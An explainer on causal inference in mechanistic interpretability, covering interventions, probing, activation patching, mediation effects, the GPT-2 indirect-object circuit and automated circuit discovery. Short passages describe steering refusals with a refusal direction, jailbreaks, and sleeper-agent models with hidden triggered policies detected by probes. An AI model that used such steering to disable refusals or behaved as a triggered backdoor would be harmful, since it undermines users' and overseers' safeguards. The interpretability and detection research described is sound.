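# Causal Inference and Description Length in Mechanistic Interpretability

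## Neural networks as causal models

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying the computations inside them. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network uses to turn an input into an output, so researchers try to recover those steps and identify which internal parts carry them out.

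The claim that one part of a network makes it refuse dangerous requests is causal. It implies that the refusals would change if that part behaved differently. Causal inference, a body of theory from statistics, computer science and philosophy, offers precise ways to state such claims and experiments that can prove them wrong.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. It first turns each input token into a vector, which in small models is a list of several hundred numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

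The attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with a key at every position so far, and turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to add up information from those positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144.

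Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave these parts a common description. Each one adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and all later parts read from that total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the sum. After two layers, the stream holds

embedding + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂

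where "embedding" is the starting vector and attention₁ is itself the sum of the outputs of all the heads in layer 1. (Transformers also rescale the stream before each part reads it, which this equation leaves out.) An experimenter can therefore take out one head's term, or swap it for a different one, without touching the other terms directly. The later terms may still change, because later parts now read a different stream.

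A component is anything in the network that an experimenter can change in this way, such as an attention head, a single neuron in an MLP, the output of a whole layer, or a direction in activation space. Activations are the values that the network's internal parts take during a run.

### Variables, mechanisms and interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and one mechanism per variable, a function that computes its value from the values of the others. The mechanisms determine the arrows in the usual causal diagram. Y is a parent of X if, for at least one setting of all the remaining variables, changing Y alone changes the output of X's mechanism. When the arrows form no loops, the values of the inputs determine the values of all the other variables. A transformer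 fits this definition, with its activations as the variables and the trained computations of its layers as the mechanisms.

An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves every other mechanism alone. The usual notation is do(X := x).

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces its method with a network that adds three digits x, y and z in two steps. One hidden unit computes S = x + y, another copies w = z, and the output is S + w. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3, w is 3 and the output is 6. Rerunning the network on the same input with do(S := 9) changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The value 9 is what S would have been if x and y had been 4 and 5. The inputs x and y are still 1 and 2, although they no longer add up to S, because an intervention changes what is downstream of the variable but nothing upstream.

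In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) take this view of causes from interventionism, an older account in philosophy. On that account, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of its values, while all other variables stay fixed.

### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of modern causal inference, sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not in general answer a question from the level above. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability, using a chat model's refusal of certain requests as an example.

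At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, labels each by whether the model refused or complied, and records the activations h at some layer. The researcher then tests whether h predicts refusal, meaning that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal). If it does, the researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both h and the refusals.

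At the level of intervention, the researcher overwrites h with a chosen value h′, runs the rest of the network, and compares p(refusal | do(h := h′)) with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference shows that intervening on h changes refusal under the conditions tested. This may not be the only refusal mechanism, since other paths through the network may also produce refusal. The effect also may not hold for a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals.

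A counterfactual question concerns a single run. For example, after a jailbreak succeeds on a particular prompt, one can ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. Extending the answer to other inputs requires a model of how the relevant variables interact.

The refusal direction, which Barez and colleagues describe, can be used for both association and intervention. Researchers compute it by averaging the activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the average over matched prompts that it answers. Measuring how far a new activation points along this direction gives associational evidence. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activations and measuring the change in refusals is an intervention, and in experiments it strongly affects refusal. Barez and colleagues warn that this success does not make the direction the only structure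 in the network that matters for refusal, or a complete account of refusal.

How much of the third level is within reach is debatable. Joshi and colleagues argue that most counterfactual claims in the field actually rest on interventions. Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps: infer the unrecorded factors behind the particular case, make the change, and recompute with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that overwriting an activation performs only the second step. This objection seems weaker for raw activations than for a hospital patient, because the input, the weights and the random seed (if the model samples its words) completely determine a run. No unrecorded factor is left to infer, so rerunning the model with the changed activation gives the answer. The objection is stronger when the question is about a concept. "Would the model have refused if it had recognised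 the request as harmful?" has no answer until someone specifies which activations would have been different, and how.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how papers word their findings. Language models, with human oversight, compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them, and about half could be read as claiming a higher level than the evidence supports. The sample was not systematic. The coding also relied on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure is better evidence about wording than about how many findings are wrong.

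### Reading information and using it

The most common source of associational evidence is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as the grammatical category of a word, from a network's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

An appendix to Geiger and colleagues' paper of 2021 contains a network for which that step fails. It also adds three digits, but its three hidden units compute x + y, x + y + z, and z, and the output gives them weights of 0, 1 and 0. A probe on the first unit reads x + y without error. The output ignores that unit entirely. Compare it with the two-step network from above:

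| | Two-step network | Network with idle units |
|---|---|---|
| Output on (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Probe for x + y on the first hidden unit | always right | always right |
| Output on (1, 2, 3) after setting that unit to 9 | 12 | 6 |

The two networks agree on every input and the probe does equally well on both. Only the intervention tells them apart.

In the second network, subtracting the third hidden unit from the second also gives x + y, so two linear probes can recover this sum perfectly, one from the first unit and one from the difference. Shifting the activations along the first probe's direction never changes the output, but shifting them along the second's does. Both probes are equally accurate, so a researcher who happened to find the first would draw the wrong conclusion about what feeds the output.

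Millière and Buckner give the example of block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might make it possible to work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word. According to the mainstream philosophical theories they draw on, an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent the feature. A standard probe tests only the first condition.

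One remedy is to turn the probe into an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing the information that a probe finds and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. For a linear probe of a binary property, the simplest version deletes the part of each activation along the probe's direction. Joshi and colleagues report that, in the paper's experiments, how easily a probe could extract a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the task.

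The test can mislead, as the network with idle units shows. Deleting the first unit's value leaves the output on (1, 2, 3) at 6, but x + y can still be read from the difference between the other two units. Deleting that direction too lowers the output to 4.5. Stopping after the first deletion would therefore have wrongly suggested that the network does not use x + y. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that unchanged behaviour may mean only that the network holds a second copy of the information or has another route. They add that deletion can damage neighbouring information, so performance may drop even if the network did not use the information being tested.

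Probes can still be useful for detection. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then follow a hidden harmful policy. A simple linear probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of detection (the area under the ROC curve). A probe can therefore serve as an alarm, which only needs the information to be readable, but readability alone doesn't explain why the model defects.

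### What is known and what has to be chosen

In medicine and economics, much of the work of causal inference is dealing with unmeasured variables. Patients who take a drug may differ from those who do not in some way that also affects recovery. This kind of hidden common cause, called a confounder, can create a correlation between the drug and recovery even when the drug has no effect. A doctor also cannot observe the same patient at the same time both with and without the drug.

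A researcher who has a neural network's weights can record every internal variable, set any of them to any value, and rerun the same input as often as needed. Geiger and colleagues call networks "completely closed and controlled systems" for this reason, and *Causal Abstraction* contrasts them with weather, brains and economies on the same grounds. Confounding can still mislead someone who only observes activations, as in the refusal example, but a researcher can always check for it by setting the variable and observing the effect.

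In one sense, the complete causal description of a network is known from the start, since its weights and functions account for every output. Millière and Buckner point out that this description, an enormous composite function, would be useless for explaining what the network does in a given context. Researchers want a much shorter causal model whose variables mean something to a reader, but those variables are not labeled in the network.

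The residual stream shows how much freedom this leaves. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space of the stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Each new coordinate would be a mixture of the old ones, so there is no special reason to treat the stream's individual coordinates as the right variables. There is more reason to treat neurons inside an MLP as the right variables, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The problem of identifiability is whether the available evidence can single out one description from its rivals. Experiments also cover only the inputs on which someone ran them, and perfect control over the network does not establish how it will behave on other inputs.

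### The indirect object identification task

Many experiments on these questions use one small task, indirect object identification or IOI, which comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small sentences such as the first of these two and looked at the next word:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
>
> When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to

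The first sentence should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, because "John", the subject, has already appeared twice. The second sentence is an example of the comparison cases, which Wang and colleagues built from the same templates using three unrelated names. No name repeats, so nothing in the sentence determines a single right answer.

"Interpretability in the Wild" studies indirect object identification because the task occurs in natural English and a short algorithm can solve it. The algorithm finds the names, drops any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. This algorithm is itself a causal model, with a variable for the repeated name between the input and the answer, so one can ask whether anything inside GPT-2 small corresponds to that variable.

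The main measure of success is the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences from 15 templates. In a sentence with that difference, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, though its average probability was 49%, because the model also gives probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI as a test case, reports about 80% for GPT-2 small on a different measure.

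The pair of sentences matters as much as the score because the sentences differ only in the names, so an activation from the second run can replace the one at the same position in the first. If the model's preference for "Mary" then shrinks, the component whose activation was replaced carried information that the answer depended on.

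## Measuring how much of an effect passes through one component

Swapping one head's activation between the "Mary" sentence and the "Anna" sentence shows whether that head carries information the answer depends on. Researchers usually also want to measure how much of the difference between the two runs passes through the head, so that they can rank all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and study the top few closely. The definitions of this measure come from causal mediation analysis, a method for studies of people. A mediator is a variable that lies between a cause and its outcome, as an attention head lies between a sentence and the next word. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts the whole of interpretability research by the kind of mediator each method uses.

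### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it also affects the disease. Judea Pearl used this example in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) to separate the drug's direct effect on the disease from its effect through the aspirin. He built on 1992 work by James Robins and Sander Greenland.

Let a stand for taking the drug and a′ for not taking it, M for the amount of aspirin, and Y for recovery. M(a) is the amount of aspirin a patient would take while on the drug. Y(a′, M(a)) is the outcome for a patient who does not get the drug but takes as much aspirin as he would have taken with it. Pearl's three effects are then

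total effect = Y(a) − Y(a′)

natural direct effect = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)

natural indirect effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

For a population, one averages each difference over its members. The direct effect is easier to define, since it only requires holding the aspirin at its old level. The indirect effect needs a different kind of definition because no variable can be held fixed to switch off the drug's own action while leaving the aspirin route open. Pearl defines it by withholding the drug and supplying the aspirin anyway.

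The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on the drug, and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. Assume also that aspirin alone does nothing for him. The total effect is 1, because he recovers with treatment and not without it. The direct effect is 0 because it gives him the drug without aspirin, and the indirect effect is 0 because it gives him aspirin without the drug. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the *reverse* change, from treated to untreated. In the reverse direction, this patient starts with both, loses the drug and keeps the aspirin, so his recovery falls from 1 to 0. The reverse direct effect is therefore −1, and the total is 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear model, undoing a change has exactly the opposite effect of making it,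 so the direct and indirect effects do sum to the total, but neural networks are not linear.

In medicine, Y(a′, M(a)) is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken on the drug. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Zhou and Wodtke, 2025) explains a further difficulty: when an earlier mediator affects both a later one and the outcome, data on people cannot in general determine the natural effects through the later one alone, even if the researchers have measured everything. Every head past the first layer of a transformer is a later mediator of this kind, because earlier heads can affect both it and the output. But in a transformer, a researcher can compute Y(a′, M(a)) directly by running the network on a, saving M, and running the network on a′ with M set to the saved value.

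### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In their example, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They measure an effect as the proportional change in this ratio, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man".

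A few components carried most of the effect. On a set of sentences that test which person a pronoun refers to, changing 10 attention heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all 144. The heads also acted almost independently, since their separate indirect effects summed to within about 11% of their joint effect in every model size. Neurons in GPT-2 small had separate effects that summed to 4.0 on the "nurse" type of prompt, but their joint effect was 112.3, so Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons work in synergy.

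Some of that synergy may come from the choice of metric. A ratio of probabilities is an exponential function of the logit difference, so contributions that add up in logits multiply in the ratio. Ten neurons that each independently raised the ratio by 60% would together multiply it by about 110, an effect of about 109, though their separate effects would sum to only 6. The heads' total effect was about 0.25, small enough that multiplying and adding give nearly the same answer. Vig and colleagues report that their results held up under other metrics, so the scale is probably not the whole explanation.

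### Noising and denoising

Researchers now call this kind of experiment activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda's practical guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), distinguishes two directions of patching. For the IOI task, the clean input a is the sentence in which "John" appears twice, the corrupted input a′ is the sentence with three unrelated names, and Y is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

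1. Run the model on both sentences and save all activations.
2. To noise a head, run the clean sentence again, overwrite the head's output with its value from the corrupted run, let everything downstream recompute, and record how far Y falls.
3. To denoise it, run the corrupted sentence again, overwrite the head's output with its value from the clean run, and record how far Y rises.

The procedure involves four different outputs:

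| | Component's value from the clean run | Component's value from the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Input is the clean sentence | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Input is the corrupted sentence | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a′) |

Noising takes the difference across the top row, and denoising takes the difference across the bottom row. Heimersheim and Nanda write that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore it. They warn that neither result implies the other.

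Two toy cases show how far apart the answers can be. Let components A and B both equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and patch only A:

| Output | Clean run | A noised | A denoised | Corrupted run | Noising score | Denoising score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When either component is enough to produce the output, noising A changes nothing because B is still on, so a researcher who relied on noising would conclude that neither component matters. When the output requires both, a researcher who relied on denoising would make the same mistake. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) added the third row to the comparison, where both methods succeed, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes running both methods and combining the results.

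Denoising can also miss everything upstream of the component it identifies. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the pair and outputs "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, but denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already reflects the clean values of everything before it. A successful denoising result therefore identifies a cross-section of the mechanism, a place where all the needed information passes through at once.

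### Choosing the replacement value

The value that goes into the component matters as much as the direction. The crudest choice is zero, the traditional meaning of ablating a component. But zero has no special meaning for most activations, and later layers may rely on a component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results on the IOI task, so they used the mean over sentences with three unrelated names, computed separately for each sentence template. This keeps whatever is constant across those sentences, such as the grammar, and removes what varies. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have kept the information that a name repeats, which they wanted to remove.

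A resampled value is the component's actual activation on one other input, as in the noising procedure above. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the main argument for resampling, which is that zeros and means push the model too far from activations it could really have. Resampling is also the only one of these choices that fits Pearl's formulas, because M(a′) has to be the value that M takes on some input. A fourth method produces the corrupted run by adding random Gaussian noise to the word embeddings. Heimersheim and Nanda say it has gone out of use, partly because the model can still answer correctly when the noise level is slightly lower.

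Resampling requires a second prompt, and the result always depends on how the two prompts differ. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds those that track the language. In the IOI task, swapping the positions of the two names while keeping their roles reveals components that track who the indirect object is, but not those that track its position.

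Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most as a metric, because each component adds its output to the residual stream and the logit difference is nearly a linear function of that stream. Probability is not linear in the logits, so adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

### The interaction term

Noising and denoising disagree by a definite amount, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out what it is. The denoising score, Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′), is Pearl's indirect effect. They call it the pure indirect effect. Subtracting it from the noising score, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), leaves

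interaction = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

so that

denoising score = pure indirect effect

noising score = pure indirect effect + interaction

The total effect is the sum of the pure indirect effect, the direct effect and the interaction. In the OR case above, the pure effect of A is 1 and the interaction is −1. In the AND case, the pure effect of A is 0 and the interaction is +1. When the output is the sum A + B, the interaction is 0.

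Papers use "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it for the noising score, and Zhou and Wodtke define it the same way. Pearl uses it for the pure effect, as do Vig and colleagues. Two papers can therefore report different natural indirect effects for the same head on the same prompts, and both can be correct. In Pearl's terms, the noising score is the indirect effect of the reverse change, from clean to corrupted, with its sign flipped. The interaction measures how far the network departs from the linear case, in which the two directions agree.

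If the input could affect the output only through M, then M's value would determine the output, and both scores would equal the total effect. No single head or MLP in a transformer meets this condition, because the residual stream carries information around every component. Let h be a head's output and r be everything else in the stream. Later layers receive only the sum r + h, and changing the names in the sentence changes both h and r. The four runs in the table above correspond to Ψ(r + h), Ψ(r + h′), Ψ(r′ + h) and Ψ(r′ + h′), where Ψ is all the later computation, including the final metric, and the primes mark values from the corrupted run.

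The toy cases fit this picture. Let r and h each range from 0 to 1. If Ψ levels off once their sum reaches 1, either one suffices, which is the OR case. If Ψ stays at zero until their sum exceeds 1, both are needed, which is the AND case. In each case, Ψ is a straight line with a bend, and nonlinear layers commonly produce such bends.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version. The interaction equals

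δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass does not change at all. It is also zero if the effects of moving the two simply add up, as they do when Ψ is linear over that region. Otherwise its size is at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the largest curvature in the region, so two prompts that produce similar activations leave less room for it. Because Ψ includes the metric, measuring probabilities can create an interaction between components that add up perfectly in logits.

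### The IOI circuit and its backup heads

To see how much this matters in a real model, it helps to have one whose parts somebody has already worked out by hand. Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Their circuit, the set of components they propose as responsible for the behaviour, contains 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
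|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | at the second "John", look back at the first and signal its position |
| Induction | 4 | produce the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | pass the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
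| Negative name mover | 2 | attend to a name and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | mostly copy names, some of them only once the name movers are gone |

"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output using path patching, a refinement of ordinary patching. Ordinary patching lets a change spread through all later layers. In path patching, the experimenter replaces one head's output, freezes all the other heads at their clean values, and lets the change reach only a chosen target, such as the final logits or the query of a later head. This isolates the head's direct influence on that target. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, called the name movers, had a large positive influence on the logits. The heads that influenced the name movers' queries were the S-inhibition heads, and repeating the step from there identified the earlier heads in the circuit.

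Each role has some evidence of its own. On average, the name movers give 59% of their attention to the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues computed what these heads would write if they attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. To test the position signal, they patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with the first two names swapped into the original sentences. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". If the model works by finding the repeated name, a sentence that also repeats "Mary" should confuse it. Adding a sentence about Mary did raise the share of wrong answers, from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one about John did not.

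When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They labelled the eight most influential of these heads (outside the groups they already knew) as backup name movers, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this.

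Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to OR gates. They consider the problem manageable because the compensation is usually incomplete. In one study they cite, backup components compensated for about 70% of the loss, and the remaining 30% is normally still noticeable.

### What the two scores give on the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both scores for every head on 1,000 pairs of IOI sentences, with resampled values from the three-name sentences. In this table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero, and the ranks run over all 144 heads:

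| Head | Group | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising score | Rank by pure effect | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | backup | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
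| L10H7 | negative | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

The interaction cancels 89% of L9H9's pure effect. It cancels more than all of L9H6's, and noising ranks L9H6 among the most harmful heads in the model, even though it is one of the three that write the answer. Both cancellations are well above the 70% that Heimersheim and Nanda found tolerable.

Denoising fails on different heads. The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads have pure effects close to zero or slightly negative. Ranking by pure effect would leave eight of these nine heads out of the top 26, while ranking by noising keeps them all. This is largely because the corrupted sentence contains neither Mary nor John. Restoring the signal about where "John" appeared can redirect the name movers' attention, but there is no "Mary" for them to copy.

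A head's interaction term combines its interactions with the rest of the network. To see which heads are involved, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also noised heads in pairs and groups. The cross-interaction is the joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses. Its sign is opposite to that of the interaction term in the toy cases. It is negative for an AND gate, where noising either input alone does all the damage, and positive for an OR gate. The cross-interaction was negative for all 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head, as one would expect if the S-inhibition heads depend on a signal from those earlier heads.

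The eight backup heads don't all act as backups. Four behave like name movers, but three of those (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) contribute about the same whether or not the name movers are working, so they are more like weaker name movers than replacements. Other backup heads do compensate. When the name movers are out, L10H2's noising score rises from +0.05 to +0.31, and L11H2 goes from hurting the right answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). The changes for all eight backup heads add up to about 1.06. The negative head L10H7 changes by more than that on its own, from −1.25 to +0.27. A large part of the apparent backup therefore seems to come from one head that stops suppressing the right answer when little signal for that answer remains.

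Groups of heads can interact as strongly as single heads. Noising the 26 circuit heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising the circuit alone had the larger effect in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Whether the other 118 heads help or hurt depends on the state of the circuit. Noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already noised, because without the circuit they push the output towards the wrong name.

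A smaller example of the same effect comes from the greater-than task, in which the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Here the components are MLPs and the replacement values are means. Ablating the layer 1 MLP in GPT-2 small worsens performance by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 MLP worsens it by 0.517, but ablating both worsens it by 1.107, more than the sum of the two. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so scoring them one at a time understates their combined importance.

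### Reporting the interaction or removing it

Denoising gives each component a score that excludes the interaction by definition, but it misses the heads that detect the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried a more similar corrupted prompt, replacing names symmetrically so that the sentence kept the same structure. The interaction nearly vanished and the two rankings almost agreed, but noising then left all four induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which had been second. The prompts no longer differed in whether a name repeats, so the experiment could not detect the heads that respond to repetition. Treating a whole group of heads as one component does not remove the interaction, since the circuit still interacts with the other 118 heads.

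Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction alongside the pure effect. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele, who argued in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (2015) that the interaction has a meaning in medicine distinct from pure mediation. In the IOI circuit, the two values together distinguish many of the heads by role. Name movers and most of the backups that resemble them have a positive pure effect and a negative interaction. Heads that matter only in a particular context have almost no pure effect and a positive interaction, and the negative heads have a negative pure effect and a positive interaction.

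The noising score correctly measures what happens when one head fails and the rest of the model keeps running, so the interaction is not a measurement error. The mistake is to read that score as the head's own contribution. Reporting both numbers requires one extra patched run per component and prompt pair, which takes little compute.

It is less clear how much the interaction can tell researchers about a circuit they do not already understand. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could infer a head's function from the interaction's sign because Wang and colleagues had already identified the groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also say that the numbers would be hard to interpret where a function is spread thinly over many components. The averages hide how much the pure effect varies between prompt pairs, which for 22 of the 26 heads is more than the effect's average size. A single head's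 interaction also does not show which other heads it interacts with. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs.

Finding the partners requires patching several heads at once. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small is feasible, but testing all 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets is not. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads only because they had a reason to knock out the three name movers as a group.

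## Testing whether a set of components accounts for a behaviour

Wang and colleagues proposed 26 heads as the circuit for the IOI task, meaning that these heads together produce the behaviour and the rest of GPT-2 small contributes little to it. Scores for single heads cannot establish this claim about the whole set, so researchers test it by ablating many components at once.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) treats the network as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output. A circuit is a subset of these edges that connects the input to the output, and the remaining edges form its complement. To run a circuit alone, an experimenter feeds in the ordinary input and ablates the complement, for instance by replacing its activations with those from a corrupted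 prompt. To knock the circuit out, the experimenter ablates the circuit and leaves the complement intact.

### Four criteria for a circuit

Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, and F(X) the performance on the task when only the parts in X keep their normal values. C − K means C without the parts in K. A toy network shows how the usual criteria differ. It outputs S AND (A OR B), where all three components equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Suppose a researcher proposes the circuit {S, A}:

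| Criterion | What the experimenter ablates | Requirement | Result for {S, A} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | everything outside C | F(C) is close to F(M) | 1 and 1, pass |
| Necessity | all of C | F(M − C) is far below F(M) | 0 and 1, pass |
| Minimality | everything outside C, plus one member of C | F drops whichever member goes | 0 each time, pass |
| Completeness | a subset K of C, once in the circuit and once in the whole network | F(C − K) is close to F(M − K) for every K | 0 and 1 when K is {A}, fail |

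The circuit passes three tests although it leaves out B, which acts as a backup head. Only the completeness test detects the omission, because only that test removes A while B is still working. Wang and colleagues used this criterion for the IOI circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers can check only some of them.

Adding B makes the circuit complete but makes it fail minimality as the table defines it, because removing B changes nothing while A works. Wang and colleagues avoided this conflict by requiring only that each member matter after some set of other members is removed. Mueller and colleagues list two more criteria, which papers measure less often. These are generality (whether an explanation covers a wide range of data) and selectivity (whether it explains this behaviour and little else).

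In circuit papers, "faithfulness" usually means sufficiency. It compares only the outputs of the circuit and the full model, often as the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers.

### Patching a single connection

Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can also test a single connection. If u is the sender and v the receiver, v alone gets the input

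residual stream − (u's output) + (u's output on the corrupted prompt)

while every other component reads the normal stream. Path patching, the method behind the IOI circuit, can repeat this step along a chain: v's recomputed output goes only to the next component, and so on until the end.

The number of tests of this kind grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs. It has about 10¹⁷ complete paths from input to output, because at each of the 12 layers a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it.

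### Automated search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, an algorithm that works through the edges from the output back to the input. It ablates each edge in turn and measures how much the model's output distribution changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, the edge stays ablated for the rest of the search. Otherwise, ACDC restores it. The edges that remain at the end form the circuit.

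The search is greedy and never reconsiders a deletion, so its result can depend on the order in which it visits the edges. In the toy network, ACDC's result is incomplete in either order. If it reaches A first, it deletes A because B is still there, and then has to keep B. If it reaches B first, it ends with {S, A}.

ACDC was also slow. Measuring every edge's effect exactly takes two runs per edge and prompt, or about 65,000 runs for a single prompt in GPT-2 small. Most later work uses an approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient of the metric, which is the rate at which the metric responds to a small change at that point. It scores all edges together in a few passes through the network.

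A gradient is misleading where the output has levelled off. Suppose the output is A + B, capped at 1, and A and B are each 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. A small change to either component on the clean input has no effect, so EAP gives both a score of zero. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted inputs. The output responds to changes in A and B at half of those steps, so each gets a score of 0.5.

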